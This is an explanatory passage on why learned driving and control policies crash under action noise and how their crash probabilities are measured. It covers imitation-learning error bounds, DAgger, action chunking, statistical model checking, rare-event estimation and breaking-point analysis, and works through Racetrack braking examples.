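Reinforcement learning does not automatically produce safe drivers either, as the high crash rates in the group's 2022 experiments show. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues write that standard deep reinforcement learning is brittle in many real-world applications, particularly in safety-critical problems. The driver that achieved near-perfect scores in 2020 had trained for a 10% failure rate on a map with plenty of room.

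### Does the explanation carry over?

Gros and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the brittleness of fast policies "might carry over to many other applications beyond Racetrack", but their experiments covered one map, one planner and small networks. There is reason for caution even within the game. In the thesis, the best crash penalty for drivers trained from random positions on a second, narrower, ring-shaped map was about 70 points, well above the best value on Barto-small. Gros concluded that no single ratio of penalty to reward could suit this kind of problem in general.

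Racing simulations with continuous steering come closer to separating the effect of the expert's safety margin from the effect of copying the expert. In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) trained a network to copy an expert that often drove near the car's limits. They found that small deviations at critical moments, such as a tight turn at high speed, could take the car over the track boundary. Without a safety term in training, the network had to copy the expert extremely precisely to stay on the track consistently, which took many passes through the data.

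In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) changed the expert but kept the copying method the same. Their simulated car raced on an L-shaped track, and a run failed if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. The fast expert averaged 5.171 seconds a lap and failed in 31 of 120 runs. A second version of the expert passed each action through a safety filter, which accepted the action only if the car could then brake and steer back to the centre line without leaving a slightly narrowed track. The filtered expert never failed, and its laps took 5.219 seconds, about 1% longer.

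Networks that copied the fast expert failed in 55 of 360 runs, or 15%. Networks that copied the filtered expert failed in 24 of 360, or 7%, and were 0.045 seconds a lap slower. Copying a safer expert therefore removed more than half the failures. The remaining failures came from copying, since the filtered expert never failed. In this simulation, both explanations for the imitators' crashes on Racetrack are partly right. The comparison is an imperfect test of time-optimal driving, because the fast expert failed more often than the networks that copied it, while A* never crashes on the dry road it plans for.

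Cao and Borrelli also tested how much the states in the training data matter. They took the final data from two kinds of training run and trained new networks on each by plain copying. In one kind, extra safety corrections had shaped the learner's driving while it gathered data, while in the other the learner had only copied the expert. The new networks failed in 13 of 360 runs when trained on the first kind of data and in 110 of 360 when trained on the second. The second failure rate is twice that of the original copying networks, so retraining itself added considerable variation. Still, the expert and the copying method were the same in both cases, and the states that the learner had visited made a large difference, as they appear to have done for DAgger on Racetrack.

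## How does a small error grow into a crash?

A single wrong action rarely moves a system far, but it can still lead to a crash for three reasons. In a long run, errors have many chances to occur at a bad moment. An error can also take a learned policy into states that were not in its training, where it may make further mistakes. Finally, in some systems a deviation grows from step to step, even if every later error is tiny.

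### Chances add up

Suppose a Racetrack car is heading for a wall at speed 5, with no room to swerve and exactly the 10 free cells it needs to stop. On the wet road, each braking action fails with probability 10%, and a single failure causes a crash. The car therefore stops safely only if all five braking actions succeed, which has probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

If the driver brakes one step earlier, the car has 15 free cells, five more than it needs. A brake that fails at speed w moves the car w cells and leaves it at speed w, with all its braking still to do, so each failure at speed w uses up w spare cells. The car stops in time if its failures use no more than five in total. One failure fits at any of the five speeds. Two failures fit in six ways (at speeds 4 and 1, for example), three in four ways, four in two ways and five in one way. The probability of stopping is therefore

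0.9⁵ × (1 + 5 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.1³ + 2 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1⁵) = 0.59 × 1.56 = 0.92.

Each of the five spare cells adds 6 or 7 percentage points to the probability. Braking one step earlier still gives the driver another five cells, which together add less than 7 points and raise the probability to 99%.

In this example, the risk of a crash builds up because the driver has to stop many times. Each failure uses up at most five cells and does not make the next one more likely. On a route with ten such stops, the driver with no spare cells finishes without crashing about once in 200 runs. With five spare cells at each stop, the driver finishes 45% of runs, and with ten, 90%. If each manoeuvre ends in a crash with probability p, the chance of a crash in n manoeuvres is at most np, and very close to np when np is small.

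Whether an error causes a crash also depends on when it happens. The fastest 25-cell dash from rest to rest, described earlier, ends with this same stop from speed 5. Errors are dangerous only during the five braking steps, because a failed acceleration in the first half just makes the car slower.

### Mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

A learned policy's mistakes take it into states that its training data did not cover, where it tends to make more mistakes. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how much this can worsen a passive imitator's performance.

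Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε per step in the states that the expert visits. Until the first disagreement, the learner passes through the same states as the expert would, so the chance of any disagreement is at most Tε. After that, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it incurs the full loss at every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. The learner's extra loss compared with the expert is therefore at most T × Tε = εT², and doubling the length of the run can quadruple it.

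In some problems, one mistake leads to many more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With correct inputs, it errs 1% of the time. When it has to use its own predictions as inputs, one mistake makes the following predictions wrong until another mistake reverses it. By Kääriäinen's formula, the learner then makes on average about 0.5 mistakes in a sequence of 10 items and 29 in a sequence of 100, compared with 0.1 and 1 with correct inputs.

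A crash can happen only once, so its bound lacks the second factor of T, which comes from costs that keep accumulating after the first mistake. Where the expert would not crash, an imitator can crash only if it has disagreed with the expert at some point, so its crash probability exceeds the expert's by at most Tε. This guarantee is still weak. At an error rate of 4%, roughly how often Racetrack's passive network chose a slower or fatal action, the bound reaches 100% after 25 steps.

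### What an expert's corrections can do

DAgger, used in the Racetrack comparison, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced the method and proved a bound of about uTε for it, where ε is how often the learner disagrees with the expert in those states. The factor u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after.

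In the proof, the learner takes over from the expert one step at a time. At first the expert takes all T actions. Then the learner takes the first action and the expert takes the rest, then the learner takes the first two, and so on. Each handover adds cost only if the learner chooses a different action from the expert at that step, and it then adds at most u, because the expert takes all the remaining actions. After T handovers, the total added cost is at most uTε. The full theorem adds a constant to this bound and assumes roughly uT rounds of training.

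If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and does not depend on the task length T, and the loss grows in proportion to T. One experiment used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space. A passive learner kept falling off, and more laps by the human expert did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries. DAgger produced a driver that never fell off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the planner that served as the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The passive learner often got stuck against obstacles because it had never seen the expert escape from that position.

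Mistakes do fairly little harm in the kart game because the kart moves at a fixed speed and the game puts it back in the middle of the track after a fall. In Racetrack, if a car is moving at speed 5 with exactly 10 free cells ahead and the learner fails to brake once, the car will crash even on a dry road, and not even the best expert could prevent it. The loss u is then the full loss from a crash. With 15 free cells, the expert could take over after the same mistake and still stop. Because u is a maximum over all the states that the learner can reach, a single state like the one with 10 free cells is enough to make it large.

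The expert's labels are also less useful in and near unrecoverable states. Once the learner is in an unrecoverable state, no action the expert labels can get it to the goal. In the states just before that, a time-optimal expert labels the fastest action, which may lead straight back to the boundary of the unrecoverable states. DAgger can make the learner's mistakes less frequent in these states, but it doesn't reduce the harm each one does.

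Standard DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert alike, whether they happen on an open straight or at the last possible braking point. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that earlier interactive methods neither need nor benefit from information about how much each action harms performance, and they develop a method that uses this information. It matters a great deal near an unrecoverable state, where one wrong action may lose a single time step and another may end the run.

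### Can a different training loss remove the effect of length?

For years these bounds suggested that passive imitation would do badly on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, under certain conditions, the length of the task does not matter. The paper uses ordinary passive imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is log(1/p) for each demonstrated action, where p is the probability that the network gave to that action. Minimising the total loss makes the complete demonstrated runs as probable as possible.

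The result depends on counting whole runs instead of steps. Suppose a candidate policy departs from a deterministic expert somewhere in one run out of ten. The chance that it matches all 100 demonstrated runs is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, whether a run has 20 steps or 2,000. A moderate number of demonstrations therefore rules out nearly every policy that departs often. With the logarithmic loss, the same argument covers networks that assign probabilities to actions. The chance of ever departing is the same on the learner's runs as on the expert's, because the two coincide until the first departure.

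If n is the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| the number of candidate policies and R the range of the total reward, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The bound does not include the number of steps explicitly, but it can still depend on it through R or |Π|. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the length of the run, and so does the bound. If the learner has separate parameters for every step, log|Π| grows too. The bound also requires that the expert be deterministic and that its policy be among the candidates. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall in general shrinks only as 1/√n.

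In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's shortfall did not increase with run length. They also proved that, when the policy shares its parameters across steps, no interactive method can improve on their bound for every class of policies. They accept that expert corrections may still help in practice, for instance when the network cannot represent the expert's policy exactly.

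Racetrack meets some of these conditions. A run ends in one reward or one penalty, and the same network acts at every step. But Gros and colleagues trained their networks with squared error, not the logarithmic loss. Their logistic regression uses the logarithmic loss, but a linear model can hardly represent an A* planner exactly. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations come from the same environment as the test. The planner's routes came from a dry road, so on the wet road a failed acceleration can push even a perfect imitator into states outside those routes.

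The theorem limits how often the learner departs from the expert, but any departure can still lose all of R. On a route along the edge of the unrecoverable states, some departures will lose that much.

### When the dynamics enlarge a deviation

Counting how often a network disagrees with the expert works for Racetrack's nine actions but not for steering angles and motor forces, because a network that commands 0.501 where the expert commands 0.500 disagrees at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner can make its average error as small as 1/n from n examples and still match the expert exactly with probability zero. Bounds that depend on exact matches are then useless, and the outcome depends on how the system responds to many tiny errors.

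In the simplest case, each step multiplies the existing deviation by some factor and adds a new error. With a factor of 0.8, errors of 1 mm per step never add up to more than 5 mm. With a factor of 1, the deviation grows by 1 mm per step. With a factor of 1.05, a single error of 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps. Racetrack is close to the case with a factor of 1, since a car that is one unit too fast goes one cell too far at every step until the driver corrects its speed. The overshoot from late braking also grows steadily.

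Small errors can cause trouble even in systems that look much safer than an unstable one, such as a pole balanced on its end. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems in which two runs that start slightly apart, or receive slightly different commands, converge exponentially. This holds both without any control and under the expert's control. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the learner is given its demonstrations but not the dynamics.

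Even here, copying can go badly wrong. The researchers construct a family of such systems in which a learner can imitate the expert accurately on the expert's own states. For every method that returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with random noise that is the same in all states, there is at least one system in the family where the error when the policy is run is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. This holds however the method uses the demonstrations, and even if it also knows the costs.

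The core of the construction is a pair of systems, each with two state variables. In the relevant demonstrations only the second variable ever differs from zero, and there the two experts behave identically. The learner has to copy this behaviour, because otherwise it imitates badly where the data are clear. For one choice of the constants, a deviation in the first variable is then multiplied at each step by

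- 1.5 + a in one system;
- −0.875 + a in the other,

where a is the strength of the learner's own feedback on that variable. One expert uses a = −1.5 and the other a = 0.875, and each removes a deviation in a single step. The learner never sees either of them do it, so it cannot tell which system it is in. Its best compromise is a = −0.31, with which deviations grow by 19% a step in both systems and become 31 times larger in 20 steps. Left alone, both systems would be stable. In the first, a link between the two variables keeps deviations in check, but the behaviour that the learner copies from the expert cancels that link.

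As imitators trained on the system from the proof, their error on held-out expert data fell, but their error when controlling the system rose. Purely random commands did better than every learned policy because the system damps out their effects. So a good score on the expert's data can be misleading.

This is a worst-case result for systems designed to be difficult, and it doesn't imply that imitation on a typical robot fails exponentially. It also assumes the learner doesn't know the dynamics. A learner that knew them could consider only policies that keep the system stable. The researchers prove a stronger result for systems that may be unstable without control. If the state has enough dimensions, every method that learns only from expert demonstrations can have an error that doubles with each step, even if its policy is not smooth or uses the whole history of the run.

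### Action chunks and deliberate noise

Robot engineers already use techniques that seem to prevent this growth. One is action chunking, in which the policy observes the state once, predicts a sequence of actions and carries them all out before it observes the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the error over a run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the run.

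Observing the system less often helps because the policy's learned feedback is what makes errors grow. Suppose the policy's reaction to a deviation makes it five times larger, while the system left alone shrinks it by a fifth per step. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation keeps growing. If it reacts once and then waits eight steps, the deviation changes by a factor of about 5 × 0.8⁸ = 0.84 over each such chunk, so it gradually shrinks. The chunk length needed grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. The policy must execute the chunk, because predicting several actions and using only the first does not help. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the robot's success rate.

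The paper warns that chunking "is not a silver bullet" because it depends on the stability of the uncontrolled system. A robot arm has this stability if a fast low-level controller moves it towards each commanded position. A Racetrack car lacks this stability because any error in its speed persists until the driver corrects it, and a driver in the middle of a chunk cannot respond to a failed brake.

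For systems that need feedback, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. They add random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations, which forces the expert to recover, and they record the action the expert intended at each step. The noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where it is most sensitive, which are also where a learner's errors would grow. Some demonstrations have to stay free of noise. Otherwise the data drift away from the expert's normal course, and the learner can be left with an error that more data do not remove. They collect all the data once, without returning to the expert as DAgger does. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise improved the imitator about as much as more elaborate methods that return to the expert over several rounds.

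Simchowitz and colleagues similarly conclude that plain imitation avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread widely and smoothly enough. Both results require smooth policies and an expert that keeps the system stable, so that the effect of a disturbance dies away.

A time-optimal expert can violate both conditions. A bang-bang policy jumps from full acceleration to full braking at the switching curve, so it is not smooth. And if noise disturbs an expert that is braking fully with no room to spare, the demonstration ends in a crash instead of a recovery. To collect recoveries, an engineer would need an expert that leaves some margin, or would have to inject noise only where there is room to recover.

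### Corrections that arrive in time

In the braking example, feedback and spare room reduce crashes only when combined. With 15 free cells the car stops safely 92% of the time, but only if the driver notices each failure and brakes again. If the driver instead carries out a fixed plan of five braking actions and then does nothing, one failure leaves the car rolling at speed 1 when the plan ends, and it will hit the wall however far away the wall is. The fixed plan succeeds 59% of the time, as often as an attentive driver with no spare cells. Either feedback or spare room alone leaves the crash rate at 41%, while both together cut it to 8%.

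A larger margin gives more time to correct an error, and how much more depends on how the deviation grows. A car going 2 m/s too fast uses up 2 m of margin every second, so doubling the margin doubles the time the driver has to react. If the deviation instead grows by 5% per step, 1 mm takes 100 steps to reach 13 cm and only 14 more to reach 26 cm. Doubling the margin then adds 14 steps, however large the margin already is, and correcting the error earlier helps far more than adding space.

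The correction also has to be right. In the paired systems of Simchowitz and colleagues, the learner reacts at every step, but its reactions increase the deviation. Demonstrations of recovery help because they show the learner which direction to correct in and by how much.

Good feedback reduces the factor that multiplies the deviation at each step to less than 1. With the factor of 0.8 from the earlier example and errors of at most 1 mm per step, a margin of 5 mm is enough for a run of any length. This assumes the controller always has enough force left to make the correction, but a car already braking as hard as it can has no braking force left to add.

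## How is crash probability under action noise measured?

The exact chance of a crash is easy to calculate for a car braking in a straight line. On a whole track, there are too many possible sequences of failures to list by hand, and nobody has a formula for what a neural network will do in each one, so researchers estimate the chance by simulation. They fix the policy, choose a noise model, simulate many runs, and count how many crash and how many reach the goal. Repeating this at several noise levels gives a noise curve, which plots crash or goal probability against the amount of noise.

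The probability of reaching the goal matters as well as the probability of crashing, because a car that drives in circles until time runs out does neither. To compare fast policies with careful ones, researchers also need the number of steps, or the share of runs that reach the goal within a set time.

### Reading a noise curve

The earlier example of a car braking for a wall from speed 5 is simple enough to give exact curves. These are the crash probabilities if the driver brakes again after each failure:

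| Chance that a braking action fails | No spare cells | Five spare cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 23% | 2% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% |
| 20% | 67% | 25% |
| 50% | 97% | 82% |

The curves differ most at low noise. With no spare cells, a failure of any of the five braking actions causes a crash, so for a small failure probability p the crash probability is about 5p, and halving the noise halves the crashes. With five spare cells, a crash takes at least two failures. Two failures can happen at 15 combinations of speeds, and nine of these use up more than five cells. The crash probability is therefore about 9p², and halving the noise removes three quarters of the crashes. The low end of a noise curve thus shows roughly how many errors a crash takes, which researchers can also search for directly. At 50% noise both drivers usually crash, and the difference between their margins is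 much harder to see.

A learned policy's failure rate does not always rise steeply with action noise. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed policies over a grid of noise levels, with 10,000 runs at each setting. One policy, which steered a simulated robot towards goals and around hazards, failed in 2.9% of runs without noise. With random errors in its actions, scaled to 10% of the action range, it failed in 3.0%. With the same level of noise in its sensor readings as well, it failed in 68%.

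That flat response to action noise is weak evidence against the Racetrack findings. A run counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or if its total unsafe behaviour exceeded a set budget, so a single bad action did not necessarily decide the outcome the way a crash does. The robot policies were also not computed to be time-optimal.

For some published curves, researchers retrain the policy at every noise level. Such curves measure how well a training method copes with noise, not how a finished policy would behave on a road more slippery than the one it trained on. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gives results of this kind for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The average number of falls was 164 without noise, 182 with action noise of standard deviation 0.05, 388 at 0.10 and 1,659 at 0.20. The increase from 164 to 182 is much smaller than the variation between the ten training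 seeds.

### Deep statistical model checking, step by step

Gros and colleagues turned this kind of testing into a formal method called deep statistical model checking (DSMC). It starts from a model of the task written as a Markov decision process, which for Racetrack includes one flag for a crash and another for reaching the goal. The model gives the probability of each action's outcomes but does not specify which action the driver takes.

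The network makes that choice. At each step, the simulator sends it the current state and receives an action. The network always gives the same action in the same state, so the next state depends only on the current state and chance. This makes the process a Markov chain, in which the current state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. Each starting state therefore has a definite crash probability, even if nobody knows its value.

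The simulator then draws runs from the chain. In these experiments, each run continues until the car crashes, reaches the goal or has taken 10,000 steps. The software estimates the crash probability as the fraction of runs that end in a crash, and the goal probability as the fraction that reach the goal. A statistical bound limits how far each estimate is likely to be from the true value.

Probabilistic model checking, an older technique, calculates such probabilities numerically from the full set of states. It can also find the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve, which sampling a single policy cannot do. However, it is hard to apply to large models. When Gros and colleagues divided one of their maps into smaller and smaller cells, the model grew to almost 150 million states, but the number of runs DSMC needed per starting cell hardly changed.

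DSMC works without access to the network's internal structure. It does require a formal model of the task that a computer can execute, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement with *PyDSMC*, a Python tool that can test a policy in any simulator with the standard Gymnasium interface.

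### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the true crash probability is p and a fraction p̂ of k independent runs crash. The Okamoto bound, proved in 1959, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²).

To keep this chance at or below δ, it is enough to have

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so the formula gives ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. This number does not depend on the length of the track or the size of the network. Halving the permitted error quadruples it.

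The bound overestimates how many runs are needed. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. It uses the exact distribution of the number of crashes and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision. The worst case is a policy that crashes half the time, and fewer runs are enough for one that nearly always or almost never crashes. In the Racetrack experiments, which used the same error and confidence, half-trained networks took more runs than barely trained ones, which crashed quickly, or well-trained ones, which usually reached the goal.

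Rougher methods can fail badly when crashes are rare. The textbook 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), which shrinks to a single point if no run crashes. Budde and colleagues tested a case where a very large reward came up about once in 1,000 runs, using samples of 500 runs. About 61% of such samples do not include that reward, and the 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. They also surveyed ten tools that set the number of runs to reach a required precision, and only two used a method with a proven guarantee by default. PyDSMC offers such methods but uses a textbook interval unless the user selects a stricter one.

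A confidence of 95% applies to each estimate separately, so on a map with 500 starting cells, about 25 estimates could be wrong by more than 0.01. One remedy is to divide δ by the number of estimates, as GS and colleagues do for their grid of noise levels. With δ = 0.05/500, the Okamoto bound requires about 49,500 runs per cell for a guarantee that covers the whole map, less than three times the number needed for a single estimate.

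### Where the Racetrack drivers crash

Gros and colleagues estimated the crash probability from every cell of the road, with the car starting at rest, and coloured the map by the result. They did this for three maps with a failure probability of 20%, using the network with the highest training return on each. On Barto-small, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1 but higher in the left turn before the goal. On the larger Barto-big and on the ring-shaped map, it was above 0.5 over large areas. It generally rose with the distance to the goal, as expected if each further manoeuvre adds risk.

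A good policy can still have a high crash probability if the noise is strong enough. In the 50% stress test described earlier, even the best achievable policy was not certain to reach the goal, so the network should be judged only by how far it fell short of that policy. At the normal noise level, the researchers compared the networks with a simple hand-written driver that brakes when a wall is near and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. It reached the goal only moderately less often than the best networks.

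Between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs on Barto-big, a network's average return rose slightly, and so did its goal probability over the map as a whole. But in one area near the start, the goal probability dropped below 0.25.

An average over starting cells can easily hide the cells from which a policy usually fails. If a policy reaches the goal with probability 0.95 from nine tenths of the cells and 0.2 from the rest, its average is 0.875. That is higher than the average for a policy that succeeds with probability 0.85 from every cell, though the second policy may be the better choice if the car can end up anywhere.

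On the ring map, a network that always started from the start line never learned to drive in the upper part of the ring, because it first reached the goal by the lower route and kept using it. This problem was visible in the heat map but not in the training curve. The heat map also showed where to start additional training runs.

Every test run on these maps starts at rest, so the tests don't measure the crash probability of a car that enters a bend at speed 5, where a time-optimal driver has the least room for error. The same method could measure it by starting runs from moving states, but this would require testing many more combinations of position and velocity.

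### Why training scores and accuracy mislead

Researchers often judge a learned policy by its training curve, the average reward during training. The PyDSMC paper checked how reliable this is by pausing after every learning step and testing the current policy in separate runs. On Racetrack and a grid-navigation task, the training curve lay mostly outside the confidence interval of the separate tests. It also peaked at a different time, so saving the policy at that peak would have meant choosing one substantially worse than the best available. The two curves did agree in some cases, but these were rare.

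This is partly because a training curve includes failures caused by random exploration, such as the Q-learner's falls from the cliff. The curve also averages over recent runs, during which the policy keeps changing. It therefore describes a mixture of policies at a noise level that was not chosen for a test.

A single score can also hide how a policy fails. In another grid task, the PyDSMC paper reports a discounted return of only 0.14, even though the collision probability was practically zero and the goal probability was 49%. The average run lasted 112 steps, and the paper concludes that the agent often stood still until time ran out. On an extended version of Racetrack with randomly generated tracks, a trained driver reached the goal in 84% of runs and crashed in 8%, so about 8% did neither.

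Policies that imitate an expert are usually measured by accuracy, meaning how often they choose the expert's action. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, explain the weakness of this measure using Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses slippery ice to a target without falling into a hole. A policy that matches the expert in every state except one, where it steps towards a hole, has almost perfect accuracy but performs badly.

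The harm done by a wrong action in one state depends on how often the robot visits that state. In this version of the game, the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 10/12 if no wall interferes, and otherwise slips sideways. Suppose the lake has 50 open cells, the policy steers into a hole from one of them, and every route to the target passes through that cell. The policy is then 98% accurate, but the robot falls into the hole at least 83% of the time it reaches the cell. If the robot never enters the faulty cell, the accuracy is the same but the error causes no falls. This is consistent with the Racetrack results, where the passive network agreed with its planner most often but still crashed more than DAgger.

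Chakraborty and colleagues therefore compare how often the policies win. Over 100 games on each of 1,000 random lakes, their expert won 93% and a network that copied it won 81%. No one could have predicted this 12-point gap from an accuracy score alone.

### Crashes too rare to count

A good enough policy may complete a test without crashing. A policy with crash probability p completes n runs without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 runs without a crash, one can therefore be 95% confident only that the crash probability is below 0.03%, or one in 3,300. A car that makes ten such runs a day could still crash about once a year. GS and colleagues give a limit of 0.04% for a policy with no safety violations in 10,000 runs. Their limit is slightly higher because it has to hold for nine noise settings at once, at 90% confidence.

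Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than setting a limit on it. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a policy controlling Go2, a four-legged robot, fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, one failure occurs about every 2,800 runs on average, so observing 100 failures takes about 280,000 runs. With 100 failures, the estimated rate still has a standard error of about 10% of its value. If a physical robot failed at the same rate, 50 trials would have less than a 2% chance of showing a failure.

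Importance sampling reduces this effort by making errors more common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. If each braking action instead fails with probability 0.1%, the driver with five spare cells crashes with a probability of about nine in a million, and ordinary simulation needs about 11 million runs to produce 100 crashes.

We now simulate the car with a failure probability of 20%, so that it crashes in a quarter of the runs. To correct for the added failures, we weight each run by the probability of its events on the real road divided by their probability in the simulation. Each failed brake multiplies the weight by 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, and each successful one by 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. If the brakes fail twice in a row at speed 5, a crash is certain, and the run has weight 0.005², or 0.000025. We then add up the weights of the runs that crash and divide by the total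 number of runs. The estimate is again nine in a million on average, and about 350 runs are enough for a standard error of 10%.

The saving is large here because a crash takes only two failures and a stop has only a few steps. When a run has many steps, its weight is a product of many factors, and a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. If the altered simulation never produces some kind of crash, the estimate omits it, and nothing in the result shows the omission. The Go2 method avoids this problem by giving every scenario a nonzero probability in its altered distribution.

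Rare failures can also come from a policy's own random choices. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) slightly change the weights of a neural network to make a chosen rare outcome more common, then correct for the change. They tested events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the settings they could check best. They have not shown this for driving or flight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies the same idea to starting states, sampling more often from critical regions that ordinary tests would seldom reach.

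Aviation engineers use a related method, adaptive stress testing, to find the most likely way for a system to fail. A second learner controls the random events in the simulator and earns a reward for causing a failure. At every step, its reward also includes the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the learner scores highest with the most probable sequence that ends in failure. For the driver with five spare cells, that would be a crash after two failed brakes rather than five.

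*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes applying this search to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid approaching aircraft, in simulated encounters between two or three planes. Failure meant a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The search finds individual failures but doesn't estimate their total probability. To estimate that, engineers use importance sampling and generate encounters that are more likely to end in a near collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cautions that neither technique guarantees safety, because either may miss some scenarios.

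### Results for one kind of noise

More runs give a more precise estimate of crash probability, but only for the noise simulated. When GS and colleagues added noise to both the actions and the sensor readings of their robot, it failed in 68% of runs with Gaussian noise and 48% with uniform noise, both at a nominal level of 0.10. Part of this gap may come from how the noise level is defined. If 0.10 is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise but the maximum error of the uniform noise, the uniform noise has a standard deviation of only 0.058.

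The timing of errors can matter more than their size. On Racetrack's wet road, each failure is independent of the last, but a real car may cross a patch of ice on which the brakes fail several times in a row. Suppose the brakes do not work at all on one stop in ten and work perfectly on the other nine. Each braking action still fails with probability 10%, but now both drivers from the braking example crash in 10% of their stops. The risk falls from 41% to 10% for the driver with no spare cells and rises from 8% to 10% for the driver with five, whose spare cells no longer make any difference.

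## How few errors does it take to make a policy fail?

The probability of a crash depends on how often errors occur and whether they cluster, and engineers often know neither. They can instead ask how few errors, or how small an error, can cause a failure.

### Counting disturbances

*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) adds an imaginary adversary to a Markov decision process. At any step, the adversary may override the policy's action with a disturbance, such as a gust that pushes a drone to the right when it was flying up. The engineer sets a requirement, for example that the drone must reach its target with probability above 90%. The policy's breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances that violates the requirement.

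In the paper's example, a drone crosses a grid to reach a target. One route passes close to some trees, where wind can blow the drone into them. Another stays far enough away that the drone can be blown off course without hitting them. Both routes reach the target in calm air, so a test without wind doesn't show which one is more robust.

On a dry road, the car that brakes for a wall from speed 5 has a breaking point of 1 with no spare cells and 2 with five. To calculate this, let b(s) be the fewest disturbances that turn state s into a crash. It is zero in a crash and infinite once the car has stopped safely. In every other state,

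b(s) = min[ b(s′), 1 + b(s″) ],

where s′ is the next state if the policy's action takes effect and s″ is the next state if it fails. This is a shortest-path problem in which undisturbed steps are free. With five spare cells, a failed brake at speed 5 uses up all five and a second failure puts the car into the wall. Waiting until the car is slower doesn't help the adversary, because each failure then uses up fewer cells.

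The tightest spot on a route determines how few errors it takes to make the policy fail. If a time-optimal policy leaves no clearance at one bend, a single error there is enough, however much room there is elsewhere.

When chance also plays a part, the breaking point depends on the requirement. These are the values for the braking car, with a 10% failure rate on the wet road:

| Spare cells | Dry road | Wet road, must stop in over 50% of runs | Wet road, must stop in over 90% of runs |
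|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With five spare cells, the car stops on the wet road 92% of the time. One disturbance at speed 5 lowers this to 59%, which violates the stricter requirement but not the looser one. With no spare cells, the car stops only 59% of the time even if the adversary does nothing, so it already violates the stricter requirement.

### Worst case and average

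The table lists worst-case breaking points, the most disturbances the adversary needs in any single run. Grover and colleagues also define an expected breaking point, the average number it needs per run. In one small example, the policy must reach the goal with probability above 0.4. One disturbance per run cannot prevent this, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. But the adversary can break the policy with an average of 1.1 disturbances by always disturbing the first state and disturbing a second state 20% of the time.

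The expected breaking point can be below 1. Suppose the braking car must stop in more than 90% of runs on a dry road. The adversary only has to ruin one run in ten, which takes an average of 0.1 disturbances per run with no spare cells and 0.2 with five. Grover and colleagues consider the expected version suitable when disturbances are frequent, but warn that it can hide rare situations in which very few disturbances are enough to make the policy fail.

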